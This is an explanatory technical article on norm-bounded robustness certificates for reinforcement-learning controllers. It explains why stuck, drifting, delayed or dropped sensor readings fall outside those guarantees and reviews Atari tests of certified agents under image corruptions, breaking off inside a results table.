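# Natural sensor faults and the limits of norm-bounded robustness certificates in agent control

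## What does a norm-bounded certificate promise?

A robustness certificate for a learned controller is a mathematical proof that small errors in what the controller observes cannot change what it does. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers, after finding that changes too faint for a person to notice could flip a network's answer. They then extended the proofs to agents, which are programs that steer a robot, a vehicle or a video game character through a long series of decisions. Each certificate covers only errors up to a stated size, and a sensor that freezes, drifts or points at the sun can err by far more.

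### States, observations and the set B(s)

At each step the world is in some true state, written s. Sensors turn the state into an observation, and the agent uses a rule, called a policy, to choose an action based on that observation. The world then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. In reinforcement learning the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The textbook model of this loop, the Markov decision process, leaves out the sensors, so the policy takes s itself as its input.

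Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model errors in what an agent observes. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds a function ν that replaces the true state s with a perturbed observation ν(s). The agent acts on ν(s), while the reward and the next state still depend on s. ν(s) can be any observation in a set B(s), including the most harmful. Although ν is called an adversary, the model doesn't require an attacker, since a guarantee against the worst error in B(s) also holds for every accidental error in B(s). Noise in a car's GPS reading, an example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), does not itself move the car, and a sensor fault likewise changes the observation but not the true state.

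The definition allows B(s) to be any set. The 2020 paper includes a toy world with three states in which B(s) contains all three, so the adversary may report any state. The best ordinary policy there has a value of 100 from every state, but 0 under the worst reports. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. The 2021 paper has a grid world where B(s) consists of the neighbouring cells. Its policy is an exact table, not a neural network, yet the adversary still leads it into a trap repeatedly.

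The guarantee covers a stuck sensor if B(s) is large enough to contain its errors. This holds even though the 2020 analysis lets ν depend only on the present state, while a stuck sensor repeats a reading of a past one. Against a fixed policy that reads only the current observation, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where a rule without memory can do as well as any rule with memory. A long run of errors inside B(s) therefore does no more harm than the worst memoryless adversary would.

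### Balls and their usual radii

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε for B(s), which is the set of observations in which no pixel or reading differs from the true one by more than ε. The other common choice is the ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The two behave quite differently on images. If every pixel in an 84-by-84 image shifts by one grey level out of 255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 84 grey levels. An ℓ2 ball just large enough to contain that change also contains an image in which one pixel has shifted by 84 levels and the rest are unchanged.

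Neither shape comes from a study of sensors. A ball takes only one number to describe, and it is convex, as the bounding methods below require. Comparability with earlier work is another reason to use one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say they use ℓp balls because many earlier works had done so. The radii in these two papers are as follows.

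| Task | Unit | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, Zhang and colleagues | full brightness range = 1 | 1/255 |
| Atari games, Oikarinen and colleagues | full brightness range = 1 | 1/255 in training, up to 5/255 in tests |
| Simulated walking robots (Walker2d, Hopper, Humanoid), Zhang and colleagues | normalised joint state | 0.05 to 0.075 |
| Ant, inverted pendulum and Reacher arm, Zhang and colleagues | normalised joint state | 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 |
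| Walker2d, Hopper and Half Cheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues | normalised joint state | 0.075, 0.075 and 0.15 in training |

For Ant, the pendulum and Reacher, the normalisation divides each reading by its standard deviation, so Ant's 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation. Reacher's 1.5 is one and a half, which is a large error. The image radii are tiny. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods struggle beyond 5/255, and even that is only 2% of the brightness range.

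### A braking car

For example, a car might measure the distance to the obstacle ahead and brake when the reading falls below 30 m. If ε is 1 m and the true distance is 35 m, the ball contains every reading from 34 to 36 m. The car keeps going for all of them, so a certificate exists. The same is true at every distance outside the band from 29 to 31 m. Inside the band, an error of 1 m or less can change the action, so no sound method can certify the action there.

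The car has only the reading, not the true distance, but the ball is symmetric, so the car can run the same check around the reading. If the reading is 35 m and the sensor is accurate to within 1 m, the car does what it would have done with a perfect sensor.

With a bare threshold this is obvious. With a neural network, somebody has to compute it. Suppose a very small network scores the two actions from the distance x:

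$$\text{brake} = \mathrm{ReLU}(45 - x), \qquad \text{keep going} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 15)$$

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The car takes the action with the higher score. The scores are equal at 30 m, so the network reproduces the rule.

Interval bound propagation passes the whole ball through the network at once. At x = 45.5 m, the input is the interval [44.5, 46.5]. The linear step 45 − x reverses the endpoints because x is subtracted, giving [−1.5, 0.5], and the step x − 15 gives [29.5, 31.5]. ReLU then clips the first interval to [0, 0.5] and leaves the second unchanged. The certificate is that the lowest possible score for going on, 29.5, exceeds the highest possible score for braking, 0.5. At x = 30.5 m, the same steps give [13.5, 15.5] for braking and [14.5, 16.5] for going on. These intervals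 overlap, so the method certifies nothing. This is correct, since a reading of 29.5 m would make the car brake.

In a larger network, a linear unit with weights $w_i$ turns an input radius ε into an output radius of $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the intervals can widen from layer to layer. If a later layer subtracts one copy of x from another, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and returns [−2, 2]. Such loose bounds can miss a valid certificate, but they never produce a false one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a tighter method, convex relaxation, which encloses each ReLU in a simple convex region and takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

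Nie and colleagues avoid the propagation by building the network so that no score can change by more than the largest change in the input. Half the gap between the top two scores is then a radius within which the action cannot change. The car's network happens to have this property. At 35 m its scores are 20 and 10, so the radius is 5 m, which matches the distance to the threshold.

### Putting the bounds into training

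Certificates computed after ordinary training guarantee almost nothing. On four Atari games at ε = 1/255, agents trained this way had no certified actions. Useful certificates require training the network with the bounds.

The agents in question are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn a value Q(s, a) for each action, the total reward that should follow from taking it, and then take the action with the highest value. SA-DQN, the version from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

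$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here a* is the action the agent takes at the clean state and c is a small positive constant. The inner part is the largest lead any other action can have over a* anywhere in the ball. Once a* leads every other action by at least c throughout the ball, the penalty stops falling.

Finding that largest lead exactly is hard, so the paper trains agents with two substitutes. One follows gradients to search the ball for a bad observation, and the other computes an upper bound by convex relaxation. On Pong, both agents kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, but 100% of actions were certified for the agent trained with the upper bound and none for the other. The agent trained with the gradient search can therefore be called adversarially trained, but not certified. The certified share for the upper-bound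 agent depended heavily on the game, at 98% on BankHeist and 48% on RoadRunner.

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses the interval bounds, which take less compute, and penalises their overlap. It adds a safety margin to the overlap, then multiplies by the difference between the two action values, so the penalty is small when the actions are almost equally good and confusing them does little harm. For the braking car at 30.05 m, the scores are 15.05 for going on and 14.95 for braking, and the intervals overlap by 1.9. SA-DQN's penalty is the full 1.9, while RADIAL's is about 0.2.

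WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN are later, related methods. WocaR-RL steers the policy toward the actions with the best worst-case outcome, and WocaR-DQN applies this idea to Q-learning. CAR-DQN trains to reduce a stand-in for the largest error in its action values, whereas ordinary Q-learning reduces the average error.

This is still the standard approach. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the penalties of SA training, RADIAL and WocaR-RL all appear in upper bounds on the same quantity, the reward an agent loses to the worst adversary. Their method also adjusts the penalty's weight during training; earlier authors had to find it by trial and error. Their adversary is still confined to an ℓ∞ ball at every step.

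### What the proof covers

For a DQN, the certificate proves that the agent takes the same action at this step for every observation in B(s). It does not show that the action is good. A car that unwisely waited until 3 m to brake would be just as easy to certify at 35 m. For agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the proof cannot guarantee the same action and only limits how much the action can change.

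Extending a certificate from one step to a whole game is difficult. If every step has a certificate, as on Pong, the total score is certain too, but only for the starting positions that have been checked. Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call their method a "certified defense" because it similarly provides no certificates on unseen data. If n steps lack a certificate and each has m possible actions, there are up to $m^n$ courses of play to examine, which is more than a million for 20 steps and two actions.

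The resulting gap can be wide. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an SA-DQN agent on RoadRunner and could certify 60% of its actions. The agent scored 44,300 under a standard attack but 0 when they assumed that at every step it took the worst action the bounds could not exclude, so its true worst-case score lies somewhere between the two.

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on lost total reward that needs no enumeration. The worst adversary can reduce total reward by at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any observation in B(s) can cause. Andam and colleagues corrected a slight error in the constant, which is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward and γ is the factor by which rewards lose weight with each step of delay. At the common setting γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. No policy can lose more than 200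 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than 1%. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, derive a version that grows in proportion to ε, so an error fifty times larger makes the bound fifty times weaker. They also prove that deleting weights from a network can only tighten the bound.

Another line of work certifies the reward of a whole episode directly, by adding random noise to the observations and reasoning about the average result. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this approach to users who care more about bad outcomes than about the average. Its budget ε covers all the steps of an episode together, so under the ℓ2 norm, a constant offset that lasts 100 steps uses ten times as much of the budget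 as the same offset at a single step.

If the car's range sensor freezes at 60 m while the car closes to 10 m, the error is 50 m, but the certificate covers only errors up to 1 m. The check on the frozen reading still passes, because every reading from 59 to 61 m leads the car to keep going. The proof is correct, but it rests on the false premise that the true distance lies within 1 m of the reading. The calculation cannot detect this because it uses only the network and the sensor's reading.

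## How do sensors fail, and how large are the errors?

Freezing is one of several common sensor faults, and each distorts the reading differently. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in a sensor's output when nothing is wrong with the system it measures. Fog and glare don't fit that definition, because the camera still works as designed, but they also give the policy a misleading observation.

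### A formula for each fault

In the formulas below, $x_t$ is the true value at time t and $y_t$ is the reading. For images, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the true and recorded brightness of pixel i, from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Fault | Reading | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y_t = x_t + b$ | wrong calibration, or a shift in a thermocouple's reference temperature |
| Drift | $y_t = x_t + d(t)$ | long exposure to heat, which can shift a platinum thermometer by several degrees a year |
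| Scaling | $y_t = a\,x_t$ | an accelerometer's crystal comes partly unglued and receives less of the force |
| Noise | $y_t = x_t + n_t$, with $n_t$ random | low supply voltage, stray magnetic fields |
| Stuck value | $y_t = c$ for a period Δ | a jammed vane, a failed converter board |
| Dropout | $y_t$ = 0, the last value or the maximum | a loose wire, a flat battery, a lost radio message |
| Latency | $y_t = x_{t-\tau}$ | slow sampling, processing or transmission |
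| Occlusion | $y_i = c_i$ on covered pixels, $x_i$ elsewhere | mud, snow or a leaf on the lens |
| Change of light | $y_i = a\,x_i + b$, cut off at 0 and 255 | sun, cloud, a tunnel |
| Fog | $y_i = q\,x_i + (1-q)A$ | droplets let through a share q of the scene's light and add a grey glow A |

*Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023), a paper on drones, models bias, drift and scaling with a gain k(t) and an offset d(t), which are 1 and 0 in a healthy sensor. A constant offset adds the same error to every reading, whereas the error from a wrong gain grows with the quantity measured. A range sensor that reads 5% too long is off by 1.5 m at 30 m and by 10 m at 200 m. According to *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), gain drift often stays within a certain percentage range. Engineers can therefore bound the error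 as a percentage of the distance, but an ε-ball bounds it by a fixed number of metres.

Stuck sensors can be hard to spot because the frozen value may lie inside the normal operating range, as *Tureis* (2026) notes for smart-home sensors. For aircraft, *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) lists vanes that jam and pitot tubes that clog with ice or rain. Pitot tubes are the forward-facing pipes that measure airspeed.

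When a sensor drops out, the size of the error depends on what the programmer chose to substitute for the missing reading, because a neural network needs a number at every input. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) report in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that they frequently see real sensors stick at one value or drop out, in which case the agent receives a default value. If the software repeats the last reading instead, the agent receives the same input as it would from a stuck sensor. They also simulate latency with a buffer that delays each observation by n steps.

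Sensors can also fail when their input goes out of range. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) describes vibration sensors whose output stops matching the input outside a certain range. Similarly, when a camera faces the sun, every pixel that should be brighter than 255 is recorded as 255, and the detail in that part of the scene is lost.

### The braking car at 20 m/s

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the braking car must decelerate at 6.7 m/s² to stop within its 30 m threshold, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. We assume it can't brake any harder.

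If the reading freezes at 80 m, it is correct at first, but the error then grows by 20 m every second. The error exceeds a 1 m bound after 0.05 s and reaches 50 m after 2.5 s, when the car is 30 m from the obstacle and ought to brake. Because the reading is still 80 m, the car doesn't brake and hits the obstacle at full speed 1.5 s later.

A delay of 0.3 s makes every reading 6 m too long, since the car covers 6 m in that time. The car starts to brake at 24 m instead of 30 m, and is still moving at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle. The error is proportional to speed, so the same delay produces an error of 9 m at 30 m/s and none in a parked car.

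If the sensor drops out and the software fills in zero, the car stops needlessly, perhaps with a lorry close behind. If the software fills in the maximum range, say 200 m, the car does not brake. The table lists the size of each error and its result.

| Fault | True distance | Reading | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 80 m | 35 m | 80 m | 45 m | keeps going, correctly |
| Frozen at 80 m | 29 m | 80 m | 51 m | fails to brake |
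| Delay of 0.3 s | 29 m | 35 m | 6 m | fails to brake yet |
| Dropout filled with zero | 20 m | 0 m | 20 m | brakes, correctly |
| Dropout filled with zero | 150 m | 0 m | 150 m | stops for nothing |
| Dropout filled with maximum | 150 m | 200 m | 50 m | keeps going, correctly |
| Dropout filled with maximum | 25 m | 200 m | 175 m | fails to brake |

For this policy, an error matters only if it moves the reading across 30 m, which is why a 6 m error does harm here and a 50 m error does not. The amount of harm depends on how long the reading stays on the wrong side.

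Which fault does the most damage also depends on the task. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods for forecasting an electricity transformer's readings on the same eight simulated faults. When the methods had to forecast all seven readings 96 hours ahead, stuck or missing inputs did the most damage to every method. When they had to forecast only the oil temperature over the same period, noise or a weakened signal did the most damage to every method.

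### Distances between images

An 84-by-84 image, the usual input for an Atari agent, has 7,056 pixels. If every pixel gets brighter by 10 grey levels, the ℓ∞ distance is 10/255, or about 0.04, and the ℓ2 distance is 84 × 10/255, or about 3.3. Most people would barely notice the change, but its ℓ∞ distance is ten times the usual training radius of 1/255 and twice the largest radius that Oikarinen and colleagues tested.

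| Change to an 84-by-84 image | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 1 grey level brighter | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Every pixel 10 grey levels brighter | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| Fog over a black scene (q = 0.5, A = 200) | 0.39 | 33 |
| A 4-by-4 white square on black moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 2.8 |
| A 10-by-10 patch of black mud on a white sky | 1 | 10 |

When the square moves, pixels along one edge go from black to white, and pixels along the opposite edge go from white to black. Each of them changes by the full brightness range, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, which is 255 times a radius of 1/255. A loose camera mount or a one-frame delay can cause a shift like this. The shift is larger than the barely visible brightening under the ℓ∞ norm but smaller under the ℓ2 norm, and neither ranking is a good guide to how much the picture has changed for someone playing the game.

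### Magnitudes and rates in practice

Balaban and colleagues collected fault magnitudes from the engineering literature, mostly for temperature, pressure, flow and acceleration sensors. Bias ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, with a median of 20%. Drift reached 6% to 75% by the end of the recording, with a median of 29%. Some accelerometers read too high by a factor of 2.5 to 4.8. At the median factor of 3.28, the braking car would start to brake 9 m from the obstacle. They warn that very few published records show real sensor faults, so the ranges indicate how large faults might plausibly be, but not how often they occur.

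Windmann and colleagues used that collection, among others, to set the severity of their simulated faults. Their largest constant offset is 0.75 standard deviations, and their largest single spike is 7.5. Zhang and colleagues trained their Ant robot with a radius of 0.2 standard deviations, so the offset is almost four times that radius. The Reacher arm's unusually wide radius of 1.5 would contain the offset but not the spike. Windmann and colleagues state that they chose these endpoints as stress tests and did not estimate them from faults in the field.

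Field counts of faults exist for some sensors. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan looked for faults in the records of four wireless networks that monitored weather, indoor climate or lake water. At 64 outdoor weather stations, about 0.01% of the temperature readings over six months were faulty, and all were spikes lasting one sample. On Great Duck Island, the light sensors produced a spike about once in 2,000 samples. A faulty converter board affected four of the nine buoys on a lake. At the worst buoy, 35% of the chlorophyll readings were wrong, with values four to five times the actual concentration.

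Many readings never arrived. In a network of 54 sensor nodes at Intel's Berkeley laboratory, the base station received half of the samples. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 nodes with usable records lost more than 60% of its samples on at least 18 days.

These were battery-powered devices from the early 2000s, so their fault rates can't be assumed to apply to a car's radar. The counts probably also miss some faults, because Sharma and colleagues had no true values to compare with and looked for readings that broke the normal pattern. This method would miss a thermometer that always reads 3 degrees too high, because it still shows warm days and cool nights.

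### Why a larger ball does not help

Enlarging the ball to cover natural errors can make it impossible to certify braking. For the reading frozen at 80 m, the radius would have to be 50 m by the time the car should brake, at a true distance of 30 m. The ball would then contain every reading from 0 to 80 m. A certificate of unchanged action would require the car to do the same thing at 5 m as at 80 m, which would be wrong at one of those distances. With the 30 m threshold, the car could be certified only beyond 80 m, where it keeps going, so braking could not be certified at any distance.

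Better bounding methods or longer training can't fix this. If two observations are a distance D apart and require opposite actions, the observation halfway between them is within D/2 of both. A policy certified at both with radius D/2 would have to take both actions at that midpoint, which is impossible. Under ℓ∞, any two images are at most 1 apart, so no policy can hold certificates of radius 0.5 for two different actions. But covering a one-pixel shift of a white object on a black background takes a radius of 1. A ball of that radius contains every possible image, so only a policy that ignores the screen could be certified.

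A designer could let the action change and require only that the car always brakes in time. The car would then have to brake whenever any distance within 50 m of the reading calls for braking, so it would brake at every reading below 80 m. Such a car would be useless in a city, and it would still fail to brake if the reading froze at 120 m. Widening the ball further leads to the situation in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where flipping a coin works better than trusting the observations.

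Much of the trouble comes from including readings in B(s) that the fault would never produce. A sensor frozen at 80 m reports only 80 m, so B(s) needs to contain only the true distance and 80 m. Sets fitted to a particular disturbance are useful for brightness and rotation, but with a frozen sensor even the smallest possible set leaves the car with a problem, because it can still receive a reading of 80 m when the true distance is different.

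### One reading, two distances

Suppose the sensor freezes at 80 m. The policy then receives 80 m whether the obstacle is 80 m or 20 m away. It should keep going in the first case and brake in the second. A policy that looks only at the current reading has to treat the two cases alike, even with a larger network or more training.

Randomizing the policy doesn't help much. If it brakes with probability p whenever the sensor reads 80 m, it is right with probability p when the true distance is 20 m and with probability 1 − p when it is 80 m. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the policy is right no more than half the time.

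This is an instance of partial observability, meaning that the observation does not determine the state. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes two common remedies. The policy can take its last few observations together as input, as the original Atari agents did with four frames, or it can use a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

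A short history of readings is not enough for the car. At ten readings per second, four readings span 0.3 s, so once the sensor has been frozen for that long, all four are 80 m and the policy receives the same input at 74 m as at 20 m. A longer memory helps only if the car has other information. If it also has a speedometer and the obstacle is standing still, it can subtract the distance travelled from the last good reading, which gives 80 − 50 = 30 m after 2.5 s, just in time. But the obstacle might be another car, and a working sensor would also report a steady 80 m behind a vehicle that is also moving at 20 m/s. To tell these cases apart, the car needs a second sensor that can measure the gap or the other vehicle's speed.

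### Faults that last

*A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) classifies faults by persistence as permanent, intermittent or transient. The worst case in the records of Sharma and colleagues was close to permanent. Near the end of the Intel deployment, the batteries could no longer supply enough voltage, and the temperature readings were wrong for days without a break. All the nodes ran down at about the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure, so a sensor could not be checked against its neighbours. Windmann and colleagues cite a similar episode in which low battery voltage affected every temperature channel on a buoy.

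A certificate based on B(s) applies to each step separately, so the guarantee holds through a long run of errors as long as each one stays inside the set. But persistent faults tend to produce errors outside the set. If a range sensor drifts by 1 cm per second, its error leaves a ball of radius 1 m after 100 seconds.

Persistence matters more for anyone who tests or trains with random errors. Suppose each reading fails independently with a probability of 1%. At ten readings per second, the freeze that makes the car miss its braking point lasts 25 readings. The probability that 25 given readings all fail is 10⁻⁵⁰, so a simulation like this would almost never produce the freeze. A policy that averages 100 readings also cuts independent noise to a tenth but leaves a constant bias unchanged.

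A lasting fault, such as a constant bias over 100 steps, is easier to correct than 100 errors that an adversary chooses separately, because the bias is a single unknown number. A policy with memory could estimate the bias, for instance by driving past a landmark at a known distance, and correct for it from then on. A model that treats each step separately can't account for this correction.

### Faults without an adversary

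Natural sensor faults happen without regard to how much harm they will do. Suppose the car's range sensor freezes for half a second at a random time in a minute of driving, and the car approaches one obstacle during that minute. The freeze delays braking only if the car passes the 30 m mark during it, which has a probability of 0.5/60, or less than 1%. Even then, the car starts braking at most 10 m late. An adversary allowed one freeze of the same length would time it to make the car brake the full 10 m late on every drive.

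Natural errors also aren't chosen to do the most damage. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255, each of the 7,056 pixels can be one grey level darker, unchanged or one level brighter. That allows more than 10³³⁶⁶ different images, only two of which are uniform changes in brightness. An agent may fail on a carefully constructed image in the ball but play well on both of those. So the lack of a certificate at a given radius doesn't mean that a natural error of that size will do damage.

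Training against the worst-case error pattern may also help with ordinary errors. Windmann and colleagues trained forecasting networks against ℓ∞ attacks, which no sensor would produce, then tested them on the simulated faults. This training was among the most effective methods on the datasets where noise, offsets and similar errors caused most of the loss in accuracy. On road-traffic data, where stuck and missing readings reduced accuracy most, training on simulated faults of related kinds worked better. These networks only make predictions, so unlike an agent's mistakes, theirs do not affect what they observe next.

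## Do certified agents withstand natural corruptions better than standard ones?

Certified agents do not consistently withstand natural corruptions better than standard ones. In two sets of tests on Atari games, agents trained against errors in an ℓ∞ ball withstood blur better than standard agents did, but under rotation and shifts they improved little or did worse. The two sets gave conflicting results for changes in brightness. Neither set includes a sensor that freezes, drifts or drops out.

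*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares standard agents with two kinds of adversarially trained agent. The standard agents are double DQNs, which use a second copy of the network to avoid overestimating the value of actions. The adversarially trained agents are SA-DDQN, which adds the SA-DQN penalty to a double DQN, and RADIAL. Korkmaz concludes that standard training produces more robust agents, but the results are less one-sided than the abstract suggests.

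Korkmaz describes both adversarial methods as certified but doesn't report how many of these agents' actions had certificates. The comparison is therefore between training methods and can't show whether an agent with more certified actions copes better with a corrupted image.

### Measuring the damage

Korkmaz measures damage by impact, the share of an agent's clean score that a corruption destroys:

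$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\min}}$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score in the game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a drop from 21 to 0 is an impact of 21/42, or 0.5, and a drop from 21 to −20.8 is an impact of 0.995.

Dividing by the clean score makes impacts comparable across games with different scoring, but it also hides how well each agent plays. If the minimum score is 0, an agent that drops from 1,000 points to 500 has an impact of 0.5, and one that drops from 600 to 420 has an impact of 0.3, yet the first agent still scores higher. Korkmaz gives no clean scores for the adversarially trained agents, so readers can't convert their impacts back into points.

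Each result is an average over 10 independent runs, with a standard error. Korkmaz doesn't specify whether a run means a newly trained agent or another game played by the same agent. If it means another game, the error bars leave out variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

### The six corruptions

| Corruption | Effect on the image | Strength in BankHeist | Strength in Pong |
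|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | multiplies each pixel by α, then adds β | α = 1.2, β = 40 | α = 1.7, β = 40 |
| Median blur | replaces each pixel with the median of a k-by-k block around it | k = 5 | k = 3 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | 1.4° | 3° |
| Shift | moves the image along both axes | 1 and 1 pixels | 2 and 1 pixels |
| Perspective change | moves the corners separately, as if the camera had tilted | up to 1 pixel | up to 3 pixels |
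| Compression artefacts | discards fine detail, leaving visible blocks and ripples | not listed | not listed |

The geometric changes are small. In an 84-by-84 image, a 1.4° rotation about the centre moves the corners by about 1.5 pixels. Median blur can be harmful because it deletes small objects. A 3-by-3 median filter removes an isolated white dot of 2 by 2 pixels, because the dot fills at most four of the nine pixels in any block and the median is therefore always the background colour.

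The brightness and contrast setting for Pong turns a grey level of 100 into 210 and makes every pixel above 126 pure white. Even a black pixel rises by 40 levels, which is 40 times the usual training radius, so an agent's failure on such an image does not violate any guarantee.

Korkmaz first tried these corruptions on standard agents in five games and compared them with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the agent switch actions. The attack requires access to the agent's network, but an image can be rotated without knowing anything about the agent. In the game JamesBond, the attack had an impact of 0.451, while the impact of the corruptions ranged from 0.635 for blur and rotation to 0.913 for brightness and contrast.

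In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and corruption, the corrupted image also looked more like the original than the attacked image did. Korkmaz measured this with LPIPS, a distance that compares an image-recognition network's responses to two pictures and tracks human judgements of similarity. Standard agents are therefore fragile too, and if they turn out to be more robust than certified agents, that would only mean that certified agents are more fragile.

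### Results at fixed strengths

Korkmaz then applied the same corruptions at the same strengths to the adversarially trained agents in BankHeist and Pong. The table gives the impact on each agent, so a lower number is better.

| Corruption | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
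| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective change | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Median blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95, meaning the agent lost almost everything, so those 32 can't be used to rank the agents. Korkmaz lists the standard agent's impacts twice, and the two versions differ by up to 0.005, so differences in the third decimal place aren't meaningful.

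The four impacts below 0.95 all belong to adversarially trained agents. The clearest case is blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN lost 0.3% of its score and the standard agent lost 98%. RADIAL also lost 98%, although it trains against the same kind of ℓ∞ ball, so training inside a ball does not by itself explain SA-DDQN's success. The cause could be the SA penalty or a peculiarity of that agent.

The other three gaps are smaller. Under blur in Pong, RADIAL's advantage over the standard agent is nearly five standard errors. SA-DDQN's advantage is larger in absolute terms but less certain, at 1.6 standard errors. Neither RADIAL nor SA-DDQN played well. If SA-DDQN's clean score was a perfect 21, an impact of 0.805 means it scored about −13 under blur. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN kept 12% of its score under the change in brightness and contrast, compared with 3% for the standard agent.

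The standard agent's largest advantage is under compression artefacts in Pong, where its impact was 0.962, compared with 1 for both other agents. This difference is 1.6 points out of 42, little more than one standard error.

But the test could hardly have favoured the standard agent, which had already lost at least 96% of its score at these strengths. The fraction of its score that another agent kept could be at most 0.04 lower than the standard agent's, but almost 1 higher. In TimePilot, one of the other three games, the standard agent kept at least a third of its score under every corruption, so a comparison there could have shown a substantial difference in either direction.

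### Weaker corruptions

Korkmaz's claim that standard agents are more robust depends on a separate experiment, which varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20 had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained agent but a negligible effect on the standard agent. Korkmaz reports that the adversarially trained agents were also less robust across a wide range of the other settings, but gives numbers in the text only for brightness.

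This is consistent with the results at fixed strengths, where the offset was 40 and the contrast also changed. If one agent starts failing at an offset of 3 and another at 30, both fail at 40. Only a sweep over smaller offsets can show which agent fails earlier.

An offset of 3.1 grey levels is 1.2% of the brightness range, which most people wouldn't see, and a passing cloud changes a camera image by far more. An agent that collapses under such a small change would be useless outdoors, so the result is a serious objection to this kind of training if it holds in general. That is hard to judge because the accompanying text names neither the game nor which of the two adversarially trained agents collapsed.

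The result also doesn't fit easily with earlier robustness tests. An offset of 3.1 levels is outside the usual training ball of 1/255 but inside the ball of 5/255, the largest that Oikarinen and colleagues used in their attacks. An agent that kept its score for every error in that larger ball would also keep it when the whole image became 3.1 levels brighter. The agent in Korkmaz's sweep may not have been robust at 5/255, or an attack at that radius may have failed to find a uniform brightening, since attacks can miss harmful images.

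Korkmaz's explanation is that training against fine-grained changes makes agents more vulnerable to broad ones. Korkmaz therefore argues that ℓp distance is a poor measure of whether people can see a change, and that researchers should reconsider adversarial training as a route to robust agents. The brightness sweep supports the argument about distance well, but SA-DDQN's result under blur is harder to reconcile with the argument against adversarial training as a whole.

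### A second test in Pong and Freeway

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of Korkmaz's corruptions on a plain DQN and an SA-DQN agent in Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The table gives game scores, so higher is better.

| Corruption | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN |
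|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | not given | 34.1 | not given |
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

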